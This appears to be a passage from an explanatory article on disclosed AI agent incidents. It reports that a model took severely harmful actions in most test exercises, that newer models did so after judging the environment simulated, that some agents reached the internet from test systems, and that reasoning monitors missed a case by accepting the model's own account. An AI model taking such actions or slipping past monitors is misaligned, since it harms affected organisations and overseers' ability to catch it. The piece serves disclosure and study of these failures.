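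The replays have the same weakness as other simulations. When they ran for several turns, another Claude model wrote the tools' responses. Each replay also started partway through an original run, so some of the misbehaviour may only have continued what the model was already doing. Anthropic also built new exercises from scratch. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of them, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

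### How cases get into the record

AISI discovered its incident because its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Anthropic searched its transcripts for signs of internet access. Both methods would have missed an agent that emitted the same calls inside a sealed network. System cards, however, often count outputs in tests with simulated tools. Because of how people collected these cases, someone who learned about agents from incident reports would probably find the execution view natural, while someone who read only system cards might prefer the emission view.

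The count of six runs in 141,006 is hard to turn into a rate, because many of those runs may have had no open route to the internet, or a task that the model could solve as intended. AISI warns that it observed a small number of events under very specific conditions and cannot yet tell how likely they are elsewhere.

The organisations that publish these records also have a stake in them. In July, Anthropic noted that its most recent model had stopped by itself and suggested that more advanced models might respond better. In the later replays, that model stopped only 5.5 per cent of the time, which suggests that the original run was lucky. Companies might also gain from making their models seem powerful, and Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators wondered whether the disclosures were a stunt for that purpose. Anthropic's willingness to correct itself counts against that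 suspicion, but the company is still not a neutral source.

Models also did much of the reading. For its wider search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no further cases of similar severity. But a reviewer that relies on an agent's own account can repeat the agent's error. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

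Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic has released the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, and said in July that it could not yet release others without exposing the affected organisations. It has since signed an agreement that will give METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to the transcripts and to Anthropic's staff. AISI also intends to have METR review its incident.
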